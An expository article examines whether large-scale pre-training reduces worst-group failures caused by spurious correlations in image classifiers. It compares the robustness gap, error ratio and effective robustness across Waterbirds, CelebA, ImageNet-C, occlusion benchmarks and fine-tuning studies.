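# Does large-scale pre-training fix the worst-group failures that spurious correlations cause in vision models?

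## Worst-group accuracy, spurious correlations and pre-training

An image classifier learns from labelled examples, and the usual training procedure rewards correct answers regardless of how the classifier reaches them. If most photographs of ducks show water, a neural network trained on those photographs will often use the water to predict "duck", alongside the bird or even instead of it. Researchers call this link between the water and the label a spurious correlation. The water is a *spurious attribute*, a property of the image that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. The shape of the bird does determine the label, so it is a *core feature*. A classifier that relies on the spurious attribute can score very well on an ordinary test set, where the same pattern holds, and still fail on most ducks standing on grass.

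One proposed remedy is pre-training, in which the network is trained on a large and varied collection of images before the target task. The argument is that a network that has already processed birds in thousands of settings should rely less on the background. Researchers disagree about how well this works, partly because they use the same names for different measurements.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

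Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the best-known test of the problem, a dataset called Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

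CelebA, the other standard benchmark, consists of celebrity photographs. The usual task is to decide whether the person is blond, and the spurious attribute is gender, because 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men are (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024, *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*). *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) lists the number of training images for each combination of label and attribute.

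| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% |

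A classifier that uses only the background would correctly label 4,555 of the 4,795 images in the Waterbirds training set (95%), but none of the 56 waterbirds on land. Real networks do better, but not always by much. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and measured 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the background-only classifier would achieve.

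The fully trained network labelled every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, and failed only on new images. With only 56 such examples, it had probably fitted those pictures without learning a rule that carries over to other waterbirds on land. Its initial weights came from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, so 60.0% is already the score of a pre-trained model. The open question is what a larger and more diverse pre-training set would add.

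Gender alone is a weak predictor of hair colour in CelebA, whereas background alone nearly determines the label in Waterbirds. Most women in CelebA, like most men, are not blond, so the best guess from gender is "not blond" for everybody, which is right 85% of the time. Gender presumably causes errors in doubtful cases, by tipping the network towards "not blond" when the face is a man's. Even so, the ResNet-50's accuracy was only 41.1% on its worst group, compared with 94.8% on average.

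The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, so a worst-group accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points in either direction. Waterbirds contains some wrong labels, which LaBonte and colleagues leave in, as is common. The CelebA task is usually to detect blond hair, but in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) had their networks detect grey hair. The imbalance there runs the other way (3,208 of the 4,010 grey-haired people in their training data are men), so their CelebA scores are not directly comparable with the others.

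*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) still reports results on both datasets. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) objects that benchmarks of this type set one narrow task and assume that researchers know the groups in advance. The objection is fair, because a good score on Waterbirds shows only that a model copes with one cue that somebody thought to check.

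### Groups and averages

Each image *x* has a label *y* and a spurious attribute with value *a*. A *group* is the set of all images that share one pair (*y*, *a*), so two labels and two attribute values give four groups. Some datasets define groups differently. For FMoW, which contains satellite images labelled by land use, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) defines the groups by world region alone. A *minority group* is one with few training examples, usually because the spurious attribute points to the wrong label for that group.

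*Standard training*, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the model *f* with the lowest average loss over the *n* training images:

(1/*n*) Σ loss(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

Every image counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the sum. A model could get every one of them wrong and lose little. *Worst-group accuracy* removes this protection. It is the lowest test accuracy over all groups:

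worst-group accuracy = min over *g* of acc(*g*)

Average accuracy is a weighted sum over groups, Σ *w*(*g*) × acc(*g*), and papers choose the weights *w*(*g*) differently. The choice matters for Waterbirds because the group proportions differ between its training and test sets. Sagawa and colleagues put half of the test birds of each class on land and half on water, so that the rare groups would contain enough images for a reliable measurement. They then weighted each group's test accuracy by its share of the *training* set, which estimates accuracy on new data with the original 95/5 pattern. Izmailov and colleagues and LaBonte and colleagues do the same. A classifier that uses only the background scores 95% with these weights, but 50% by a simple count of correct test answers.

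This probably explains why two networks with almost the same worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds have published averages about ten points apart. A convolutional model pre-trained on ImageNet, tested by Ghosal and colleagues, reached 60.3% on the worst group and 87.0% on average, against 60.0% and 97.3% for the ResNet-50 above. Differences between the networks may account for part of the ten-point gap, but a different weighting would produce a gap of about that size. As a result, the difference between average and worst-group accuracy is 27 points for the first model and 37 for the second, although both do about equally badly on the worst group.

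### Pre-training and how to use its result

The smallest pre-training set in common use, ImageNet-1k, has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. ImageNet-21k, the full collection, has 21,841 categories and about 14 million images. Ghosal and colleagues, who give the figure as 12.8 million, found that it raised Waterbirds scores over ImageNet-1k. Technology companies have assembled larger collections. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) included networks trained on Google's internal set of 300 million images and on a billion pictures from Instagram. More recent models learn from images paired with text, typically captions from the web. The largest that Cohen-Wang and colleagues examined was trained on two billion such pairs. The bigger sets also cover more kinds of object and come from different sources, so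 it is hard to attribute an improvement to size or any other single property.

A pre-trained network has a feature extractor *e*, which turns an image into a list of numbers (its *features*, or embedding), and a final layer *h*, which turns those numbers into a label. Methods for using the network differ in which part they change and on what data.

In *full fine-tuning*, researchers fit a new final layer and continue training all the weights on the new task's data. This tends to give the highest ordinary accuracy. It also lets the biased data change the features, so training on images whose background predicts the answer can undo whatever pre-training contributed.

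A *linear probe* freezes the feature extractor and trains only a linear classifier on its features. The classifier can still learn the bias of the new data, even though the features stay fixed. If the features encode both the bird and the background, a probe trained on Waterbirds is likely to give weight to both, because both predict the label in the training data.

*Last-layer retraining* deals with that by changing the data. Izmailov and colleagues describe the best-known version, Deep Feature Reweighting. They take a trained network, usually one that has already had standard training on the biased task, and discard its final layer. They run held-out images through the extractor, with equal numbers from every group so that background no longer predicts the label. They then fit a logistic regression to the resulting features ten times, on different balanced subsets, and average the weights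 for stability to form the new final layer. Although the procedure requires group labels for the held-out images, it separates failures caused by features that lack the core information from failures caused by a final layer that uses it poorly. Worst-group accuracy alone doesn't normally distinguish the two.

*Zero-shot classification* labels images without training on the task, using a model such as OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from image-text pairs to place a picture and its description close together in one embedding space. The user writes a short description for each label, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and the model assigns each image the label whose description is nearest. The model cannot have learned from the 95/5 split of the Waterbirds training set because it never saw that split. If it confuses background with bird, the cause is pre-training or the wording of the descriptions.

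### Four ways to express a gain

The simplest measure is the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points. If pre-training on a larger dataset raises it from 60% to 80%, the gain is 20 points. This gain matters most to anyone who relies on the classifier for the worst group, but it could come from reduced reliance on the spurious correlation or from a general improvement across all groups.

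The *robustness gap*, average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy, is meant to make that separation. It shrinks when the worst group gains more points than the average does. The gap has the weighting problem described above, and it also tends to close as models approach 100% accuracy, because accuracy cannot go any higher.

Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, use a ratio of errors. They had people annotate the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set for sixteen factors, such as pose, lighting and occlusion, and then computed for each factor

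error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) / (1 − overall accuracy)

A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference to the error rate, and a ratio of 2 means errors are twice as common when the factor is present. They prefer this ratio to plain accuracy because the annotated images belong to the same set used to compute overall accuracy. A model with 100% overall accuracy must have 100% on every factor, so better models eventually improve on every factor, whether or not their weak points have changed. The same reasoning applies to the worst group.

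On Waterbirds, a fully trained ResNet-50 has a worst-group error of 40.0% and an average error of 2.7%, a ratio of 14.8. The version stopped after one pass has errors of 93.3% and 6.2%, a ratio of 15.0. The ratios are nearly equal, although the first model gets most waterbirds on land right and the second misses nearly all of its worst group. The ratio also depends on how the groups are weighted in the average, even more than the gap between average and worst-group accuracy does. A classifier that uses only the background has a ratio of 20 with training-set weights and 2 when every test image counts equally.

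*Effective robustness* compares a model with other models instead of comparing its groups with each other. Taori and colleagues motivate it with two hypothetical classifiers. One falls from 80% on ordinary test data to 75% on shifted data, meaning data that differ from the training set in some systematic way; the other falls from 90% to 76%. The latter has the higher score on the shifted data, but only by a single point, and given its lead on ordinary data one would have expected more. Their definition is

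effective robustness = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

where acc₁ is ordinary accuracy, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted data, and β gives the shifted accuracy that standard models typically reach at that level of ordinary accuracy. In studies of pre-training, the standard models are ones trained from scratch on the task. Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply the idea to groups by letting worst-group accuracy take the place of acc₂.

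The measure is only as reliable as β, which rests on an empirical regularity. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models and plotted shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy for each pair of datasets. They scaled both axes with the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which makes the step from 98% to 99% about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. On those axes, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variance for 219 ImageNet models tested on a re-collected ImageNet test set, and 98.4% for 162 models tested on later satellite images from FMoW, where the score was accuracy on the worst region. Changing a model's architecture, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but hardly ever off it.

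Pre-trained models sometimes break the pattern. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet pre-training left models on the same line for the satellite images but moved them to a different one for wildlife photographs from camera traps. In other cases there is no clear line. On tissue slides from a new hospital, for example, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95%.

Spurious correlations are one of the settings where it is least safe to assume a linear relation between accuracy before and after a distribution shift. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, plotted accuracy on the minority part of the data against accuracy on the majority part and found a curve that bent more sharply as the spurious correlation grew stronger. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant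 features can even reverse the relation, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse after the shift. Cohen-Wang and colleagues sensibly restrict themselves to cases where the linear fit is strong, but their conclusions therefore rest only on those cases.

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose researchers fine-tune two networks on the same biased task, one pre-trained on a small dataset and the other on a large one. Suppose also that networks trained from scratch typically score 60% on the worst group when their average accuracy is 90%, and 80% when it is 97%.

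| | Small pre-training set | Large pre-training set |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 97% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Robustness gap | 30 points | 17 points |
| Error ratio | 40/10 = 4.0 | 20/3 ≈ 6.7 |
| Effective robustness | 0 points | 0 points |

With the larger pre-training set, the worst group's error rate fell by half, from 40% to 20%, while the average error rate fell by 70%, from 10% to 3%. Worst-group accuracy therefore rose by 20 points, and the gap between average and worst-group accuracy nearly halved, which most readers would take as clear success. But the ratio of worst-group to average error rose by two thirds, which on its own would suggest that the larger pre-training set made the model's performance less even across groups. Effective robustness did not change. The error ratio grows whenever average error falls by a larger proportion than worst-group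 error. Since the gap equals the average error times (error ratio − 1), it can shrink while the ratio grows if average error falls fast enough.

Halving the errors in the worst group is a real improvement for people whose photographs fall in it, regardless of how accuracy changed for other groups. It is much weaker evidence that the network has stopped using the background. A network could produce the same results by getting better at recognising birds in general while still giving the background the same weight in doubtful cases.

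## Gains on average accuracy, image corruptions and occlusion

To tell whether pre-training helps the worst group more than it helps with images in general, we need to compare its effect on worst-group accuracy with its effect on average accuracy and on difficulties unrelated to any spurious correlation, such as image corruption and occlusion. Both hide or distort the core feature, but neither normally suggests a wrong label the way water behind a landbird does.

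### Corrupted images

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich created the standard corruption benchmark, ImageNet-C, in 2019 by damaging the ImageNet validation images in fifteen ways. Three corruptions add noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four blur the picture (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), three imitate weather (snow, frost and fog), and five are digital (brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption comes at five severities, so the benchmark holds 75 damaged copies of each of the 50,000 images. By definition, models train without these corruptions, so ImageNet-C is an out-of-support shift, one that introduces kinds of image absent from the task's training data. In Waterbirds, by contrast, every combination of bird and background occurs in the training set.

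The usual score is the *mean corruption error*, or mCE, which Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, define as

mCE = (1/15) Σ over *c* of [ Σₛ E(*f*, *c*, *s*) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, *c*, *s*) ]

where E is the error rate for corruption *c* at severity *s*. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, is a fixed baseline. Dividing by its errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. A model with an mCE of 50% makes about half as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images.

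A second score, the relative corruption error (rCE), first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures only the error that corruption adds. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k has an mCE of 68.0% but an rCE of 98.3%. It makes about a third fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption raises its error rate by almost as many percentage points as it raises AlexNet's. Nearly all of its advantage on corrupted images therefore comes from its higher accuracy on clean ones.

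### DINOv3, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2

DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, has 6.7 billion parameters and learned from images alone. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared the model with its predecessor, DINOv2, and with SigLIP 2, a Google model that learned from more than 40 billion image-text pairs. They froze each network, trained a linear probe on ImageNet-1k and tested the probe on other datasets without further training. Those datasets included ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet categories, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and in odd places.

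| Test set | DINOv2 | SigLIP 2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation (accuracy) | 87.3% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-R (accuracy) | 81.1% | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (accuracy) | 65.4% | 71.8% | 71.3% |
| ObjectNet (accuracy) | 66.4% | 78.6% | 79.0% |
| ImageNet-C (error score, lower is better) | 24.1 | 30.0 | 19.6 |

From DINOv2 to DINOv3, accuracy rose by only 1.1 points on the ordinary validation set, but by 5.9 points on sketches, 10.0 on renditions and 12.6 on ObjectNet. In relative terms, ordinary errors fell by 9%, the ImageNet-C score by 19% and ObjectNet errors by 38%. The ratio of errors on unfamiliar images to ordinary errors therefore fell, which is the pattern one would hope to see on a worst group. On a version of the validation set with corrected labels, errors fell by only about 5%, so wrong labels don't seem to explain the small drop in ordinary errors.

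The gains cannot all be attributed to the amount of data, because Siméoni and colleagues also changed the size of the network, the training method and the selection of images. They mixed ImageNet-1k into the pre-training data, so the network had already processed photographs much like the ones in the validation set. The size of the deployed network does not explain the gains, however. The 300-million-parameter version of DINOv3 beats the DINOv2 model of similar size by 9.0 points on ImageNet-R and 10.1 on ObjectNet, although it learned by imitating the 6.7-billion-parameter version. The smallest versions differ by less, 6.4 and 3.1 points.

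SigLIP 2 has the highest ordinary accuracy of the three and roughly matches DINOv3 on renditions, sketches and ObjectNet, but its ImageNet-C score is 53% worse. Training on image-text pairs does not seem to be the cause, because Perception Encoder, another image-text model in the same comparison, has almost the same ordinary accuracy (89.3%) and a much better ImageNet-C score (22.7). Even after tens of billions of training examples, a model can evidently do well on one kind of unfamiliar image and poorly on another, so none of these scores can replace a measurement of worst-group accuracy.

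### What more data buys on corrupted images

Wang and colleagues ran the same corruption tests on many networks, some trained only on ImageNet-1k and others pre-trained on larger collections and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. The table shows their results for two sizes of vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. ViT-B has 87 million parameters and ViT-L has 304 million. The error ratio is the error on ImageNet-C divided by the error on clean images.

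| Network | Pre-training data | Clean error | Corrupted error | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 22.0% | 48.7% | 2.2 |
| ViT-B | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 14.9% | 40.0% | 2.7 |
| ViT-B | LAION-2B (2 billion pairs) | 14.8% | 39.8% | 2.7 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k | 15.6% | 31.2% | 2.0 |
| ViT-L | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 12.4% | 30.1% | 2.4 |
| ViT-L | LAION-2B (2 billion pairs) | 13.7% | 38.1% | 2.8 |

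For ViT-B, moving from 14 million labelled images to 2 billion captioned ones (LAION-2B) cut clean errors by a third and corrupted errors by 18%, a useful gain of nine points of accuracy on corrupted images. But the ratio of corrupted to clean errors rose from 2.2 to 2.7, because clean errors fell by a larger proportion. For ViT-L, the same change of data cut clean errors by 12% but raised corrupted errors by 22%. OpenAI's collection, a fifth of the size of LAION-2B, gave better results on both measures.

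These rows differ in more than the number of images. ImageNet-21k has category labels, while the other two datasets have captions, and the ViT-L networks use slightly different patch sizes. Labels may matter a good deal. Adding a second round of pre-training on ImageNet-12k, a labelled set, after LAION-2B lowered ViT-L's error on corrupted images from 38.1% to 31.5%, about the level reached with ImageNet-21k alone.

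Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and datasets improve corruption robustness, but by too little to justify the extra computation. This is partly a judgement about how much computation the improvement is worth, and some of their own figures weaken it. With ImageNet-21k held fixed, moving from ViT-B to ViT-L cut corruption error from 48.7% to 31.2%, a sizeable gain for three and a half times as many parameters. Their case is stronger where a smaller model does better. A convolutional network with 26 million parameters, trained to imitate a larger network, reached an mCE of 52.8%, lower than the 58.9% of a fine-tuned network from the same family with 937 million parameters.

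Data augmentation, the random alteration of training images, is another alternative that needs little extra compute. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, report ImageNet-C accuracy for several versions of ViT-B. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k gave 58.3%. Pre-training on the same dataset with AugReg, a recipe of augmentation and regularisation, gave 66.5%, more than the 63.0% from LAION-2B. Hwang and colleagues explain that AugReg includes several of the benchmark's corruptions, such as changes in brightness and contrast, so the network had in effect trained on part of the test.

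Large web datasets may provide similar training unintentionally. Wang and colleagues warn that the internet images in LAION-2B and OpenAI's dataset may include the same kinds of corruption that ImageNet-C applies. A good ImageNet-C score would then reflect familiarity with blurred or compressed images. That familiarity is useful for classifying such images, but it gives little reason to expect a gain on waterbirds in a forest.

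### Covered and missing objects

Researchers test occlusion by deleting parts of an image, by covering parts of it with artificial shapes, or by collecting photographs in which a real object blocks the view. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) used deletion in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*. They divided each ImageNet image into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches and blacked out a chosen number of them. In one version, they picked the patches at random. In two others, they used the attention map of a separate network to remove the main object first or the background first.

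A ResNet-50 scored 0.1% with half of the image patches removed at random, while DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, scored 70%. The larger DeiT-B still scored 37% with 90% of the image removed. Naseer and colleagues also measured the correlation between each network's features before and after half the image was removed. It was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for the ResNet-50.

Both kinds of network were trained on ImageNet, so the difference comes from architecture and training recipe, not the amount of pre-training data. Vision transformers of this kind are trained with heavy augmentation, which probably helped. The test also suits them because the deleted squares line up with the patches a transformer divides the image into. A ResNet has no such grid, and each black square adds four sharp edges that were in none of its training images.

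van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, varied the pre-training as well. They collected about 50 photographs of each of 18 types of military vehicle and covered them with grey in five patterns. Three were large and regular (a blind sliding across the picture, vertical bars and a grid), and two were fine and scattered (rain and snow). For each pattern they raised the covered share from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, and they summarised the results as

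NAUC = (average accuracy over all levels of occlusion) / (accuracy with no occlusion)

NAUC (normalised area under the curve) is a model's average accuracy under occlusion divided by its clean accuracy. It therefore rises only if accuracy under occlusion grows by a larger proportion than clean accuracy.

Two families of CLIP-style models, CLIPA and the Perception Encoder, were tested as zero-shot vehicle classifiers. At about 300 million parameters, the CLIPA model had a clean accuracy of 55.6% and an average NAUC (the share of clean accuracy kept under occlusion) of 65.1%, against 81.0% and 71.8% for the Perception Encoder. Average accuracy under occlusion was therefore about 36% for CLIPA and 58% for the Perception Encoder, a difference of 22 points. With CLIPA's NAUC, the Perception Encoder would still have reached about 53%. Roughly three quarters of the gain thus came from recognising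 vehicles better in general, and one quarter from losing proportionally less accuracy when something covered them.

The Perception Encoder had better training data, but it also had heavier augmentation, a larger text encoder and, in this comparison, sharper input images, so the effect of the data alone is unknown. Larger models did better within each family. The largest CLIPA model, with 1.85 billion parameters, reached 68.5% clean accuracy and 72.0% NAUC, both higher than the smaller CLIPA model trained on the same billion-pair dataset.

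A normalised score can mislead because it can fall while absolute accuracy rises. In the same study, van Woerden and colleagues trained a linear probe on the 300-million-parameter CLIPA model, which raised its clean accuracy from 55.6% to 88.0% but lowered its NAUC for snow from 54.0% to 36.0%. They describe this as a loss of robustness, but average accuracy in snow rose slightly in absolute terms, from about 30% to about 32%. Almost none of the 32-point gain on clean images carried over to snow. Full fine-tuning did somewhat better, with a NAUC for snow of 44.5%. Small differences between models deserve little weight, because the test set has only about 30 images per vehicle and van Woerden and colleagues ran each evaluation once.

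Grey bars and artificial snow only approximate real obstacles. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) built a larger test from video frames, with 88,000 cropped images of 23 kinds of object labelled as unobstructed, up to half hidden, or more than half hidden. Twenty people also classified a subset. Vision transformers were more accurate than convolutional networks and only modestly worse than the human volunteers. Networks fell much further behind people when the object appeared through gaps in a fence or foliage. This agrees with the vehicle results, where scattered snow and rain reduced accuracy more than large solid shapes covering the same area.

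Training on occluded images addresses occlusion directly. *OASIC* (2026) fine-tunes several copies of a model on images with random grey regions, using a different maximum share of the image covered for each copy. A copy performs best on test images whose occlusion is close to its maximum, so the method estimates how much of a new image is hidden and selects the matching copy. It does not depend on a larger pre-training set and, like AugReg, prepares the model for a known problem.

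### Fewer errors of the same kinds

The most direct evidence on how data size affects recognition of naturally occluded objects comes from ImageNet-X, the annotated validation set whose error ratio appeared in the previous section. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had annotators compare each image with three typical images of its class, chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them most confidently. Annotators ticked every factor that set the image apart and explained their choice in writing. Two of the factors cover occlusion, one by another object and one by a person or a hand. Since most images differ from the typical ones in several ways, the analysis uses only the factor that best matches each image's written explanation.

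One vision transformer in the study had an overall accuracy of 84%, or an error rate of 16%. Its error ratios for texture, occlusion and subcategory (an unusual breed or type within the class) were between 2.02 and 2.11, so it got about a third of the occluded objects wrong.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues then compared four groups of models: supervised models trained on ImageNet-1k, supervised models trained on more data, self-supervised models, and models trained specifically for robustness. Larger training sets raised accuracy across the factors, including on occluded objects. However, the error ratios were similar in all four groups, and texture, subcategory and blocking by another object remained among the worst factors whatever the amount of data. The exception was blocking by a person, where models trained on more data had a lower ratio.

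The occlusion figures rest on few images. An object blocking the view is the main factor in only 80 of the 50,000 images, and a person blocking it in 60. For 80 images, an error ratio of 2.1 has a margin of error of about ±0.65, so a moderate improvement could easily go undetected. The models also date from 2022 or earlier. DINOv3's large gains on ObjectNet give reason to doubt that the pattern holds for every newer model, although ObjectNet tests viewpoint and setting more than occlusion.

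Background is among the factors that hurt models' accuracy least, but this is weak evidence that models handle spurious correlations well. Background is the main factor in 14,743 of the 50,000 images, and the label means only that the background differs from those of the three typical photographs. Spurious correlations are dangerous when the background is typical of a *different* class. ImageNet-X doesn't label those images separately, so a low error rate over all 14,743 images could hide a high one on them.

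In published results on corruption and occlusion, models that learned from more data usually make fewer errors on difficult images. How the ratio of these errors to ordinary errors changes depends on the models. It fell between DINOv2 and DINOv3, stayed about level in ImageNet-X and rose for the ViT-B networks that Wang and colleagues tested.

### How fine-tuning can reverse the gain

Most of the pre-trained models above were either used with frozen features or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Many practical tasks have far fewer examples than ImageNet-1k. Hwang and colleagues built ImageNet-RIB (Robustness Inheritance Benchmark) to measure how much robustness remains after fine-tuning on such tasks.

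The benchmark uses eight variants of ImageNet: ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet, a re-collected test set, a set of especially hard photographs, a cartoon version and a drawing version. Hwang and colleagues fine-tune a model on one variant and measure the change in its accuracy on the other seven, then repeat this for each variant and average the changes. All the models in the main comparison had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, so they started with a working classifier for the categories. The table gives results for full fine-tuning of ViT-B. The "before" column is the average of the eight starting accuracies.

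| Pre-training data | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k with AugReg | 41.8% | 43.1% | +1.3 points |
| ImageNet-21k | 48.9% | 48.8% | −0.1 points |
| ImageNet-21k with AugReg | 56.6% | 51.1% | −5.5 points |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 60.6% | 22.6% | −38.0 points |
| LAION-2B | 60.4% | 22.3% | −38.1 points |

The two models with the most pre-training data went from best to worst, finishing well below the others. Their high starting point gave them more to lose, but it cannot fully explain the drop, because the ImageNet-21k model with AugReg started only four points lower and lost 5.5 points rather than 38.

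Hwang and colleagues checked several other explanations for the loss. Among CLIP models of one design, the average change was −7.3 points after pre-training on 100 million LAION pairs, −23.8 after 400 million and −33.0 after 2 billion, so training on image-text pairs alone does not explain it. Ordinary overfitting is also unlikely, because the models that collapsed learned the new data more slowly than the others. The drawings and cartoons do not explain the loss either, since fine-tuning on the ordinary ImageNet validation photographs caused a similar collapse. The size of the fine-tuning set did matter. Fine-tuning a LAION-2B model on only a few ImageNet images per class lowered its accuracy on the shifted datasets and on ImageNet itself.

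That last detail affects how worrying the result is, because a model that gets worse at ordinary ImageNet photographs after training on more of them has suffered general damage, which a careful engineer would probably notice and try to prevent. Hwang and colleagues found the same forgetting at a much lower learning rate, so reducing the learning rate is not enough to fix it. Methods that change less of the network did far better. The LAION-2B model lost only 2.0 points on average with a linear probe and 3.6 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. It still lost 21.6 points with WiSE-FT, which averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues say they do not know the mechanism behind the forgetting.

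ImageNet-RIB measures average accuracy on whole datasets. It does not divide them into groups, and none of its fine-tuning sets deliberately ties a label to a background, so it cannot show what happens to the worst group. It does show that fine-tuning can greatly change a pre-trained model's robustness.

*On the Connection Between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, by Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), is more favourable to large datasets. It studied how the choice of pre-training data affects robustness after fine-tuning on tasks from WILDS, a collection of real-world distribution shifts. According to Hwang and colleagues, it found that more pre-training data helped but greater diversity within each class did not. This counts against the usual argument that a network relies less on the background after seeing birds in thousands of settings. If that were the main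 mechanism, greater diversity within each class should have helped.

The two findings about quantity may be compatible. Hwang and colleagues find the largest losses when the fine-tuning set is small, and they argue that earlier work paid too little attention to the size of that set. If they are right, the risk of such losses should be greater for Waterbirds, which has 4,795 training images, than for CelebA, which has more than 160,000.

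## Worst-group accuracy after fine-tuning on biased data

Ghosal and colleagues used Waterbirds to test whether a larger pre-training set improves worst-group accuracy when the fine-tuning data are biased. They used standard training to fine-tune all the weights of networks pre-trained on either ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k, which is roughly ten times larger.

### Ten times as many pre-training images

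The study compared transformers with convolutional networks, in three sizes each. The transformers were ViT, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, and DeiT, which has the same architecture but was pre-trained on ImageNet-1k. The convolutional networks were BiT (Big Transfer) models, which are based on ResNet, with one version for each pre-training set. ViT-B, the largest ViT, was fine-tuned for 2,000 steps of 512 images, or about 214 passes through the Waterbirds training set, while the BiT networks were fine-tuned for 500 steps, or about 53 passes.

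The table shows the largest network of each family. Consistency is the share of correctly classified birds that keep their label when the background changes from water to land or the reverse.

| | DeiT-B, ImageNet-1k | ViT-B, ImageNet-21k | BiT R50x3, ImageNet-1k | BiT R50x3, ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 85.9% | 96.8% | 87.0% | 94.9% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 44.6% | 89.3% | 60.3% | 80.5% |
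| Robustness gap | 41.3 points | 7.5 points | 26.7 points | 14.4 points |
| Error ratio | 55.4/14.1 = 3.9 | 10.7/3.2 = 3.3 | 39.7/13.0 = 3.1 | 19.5/5.1 = 3.8 |
| Consistency | 71.9% | 93.9% | 77.8% | 92.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 44.7 points for the transformer and 20.2 for the convolutional network. These gains are too large to be due to chance, since the Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on land, which gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about four points. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy also shrank in both pairs.

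The ratio of worst-group to average error, however, moved in opposite directions in the two comparisons. It fell slightly between DeiT-B and ViT-B, as average errors fell by 77% and worst-group errors by 81%. It rose for BiT, where average errors fell by 61% and worst-group errors by only 51%.

The transformer's lower ratio could easily be noise. Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned each ImageNet-21k network three times, and ViT-B's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of about two points. A two-point change either way would put its ratio between 2.7 and 3.9, and DeiT-B's ratio is 3.9. For the next size down, the ratio rose from 3.4 to 3.9. The rise for BiT is more convincing because it appears in all three sizes. These ratios cannot be compared with the 14.8 for Sagawa and colleagues' fully trained ResNet-50, because the two studies seem to weight the groups differently in their averages.

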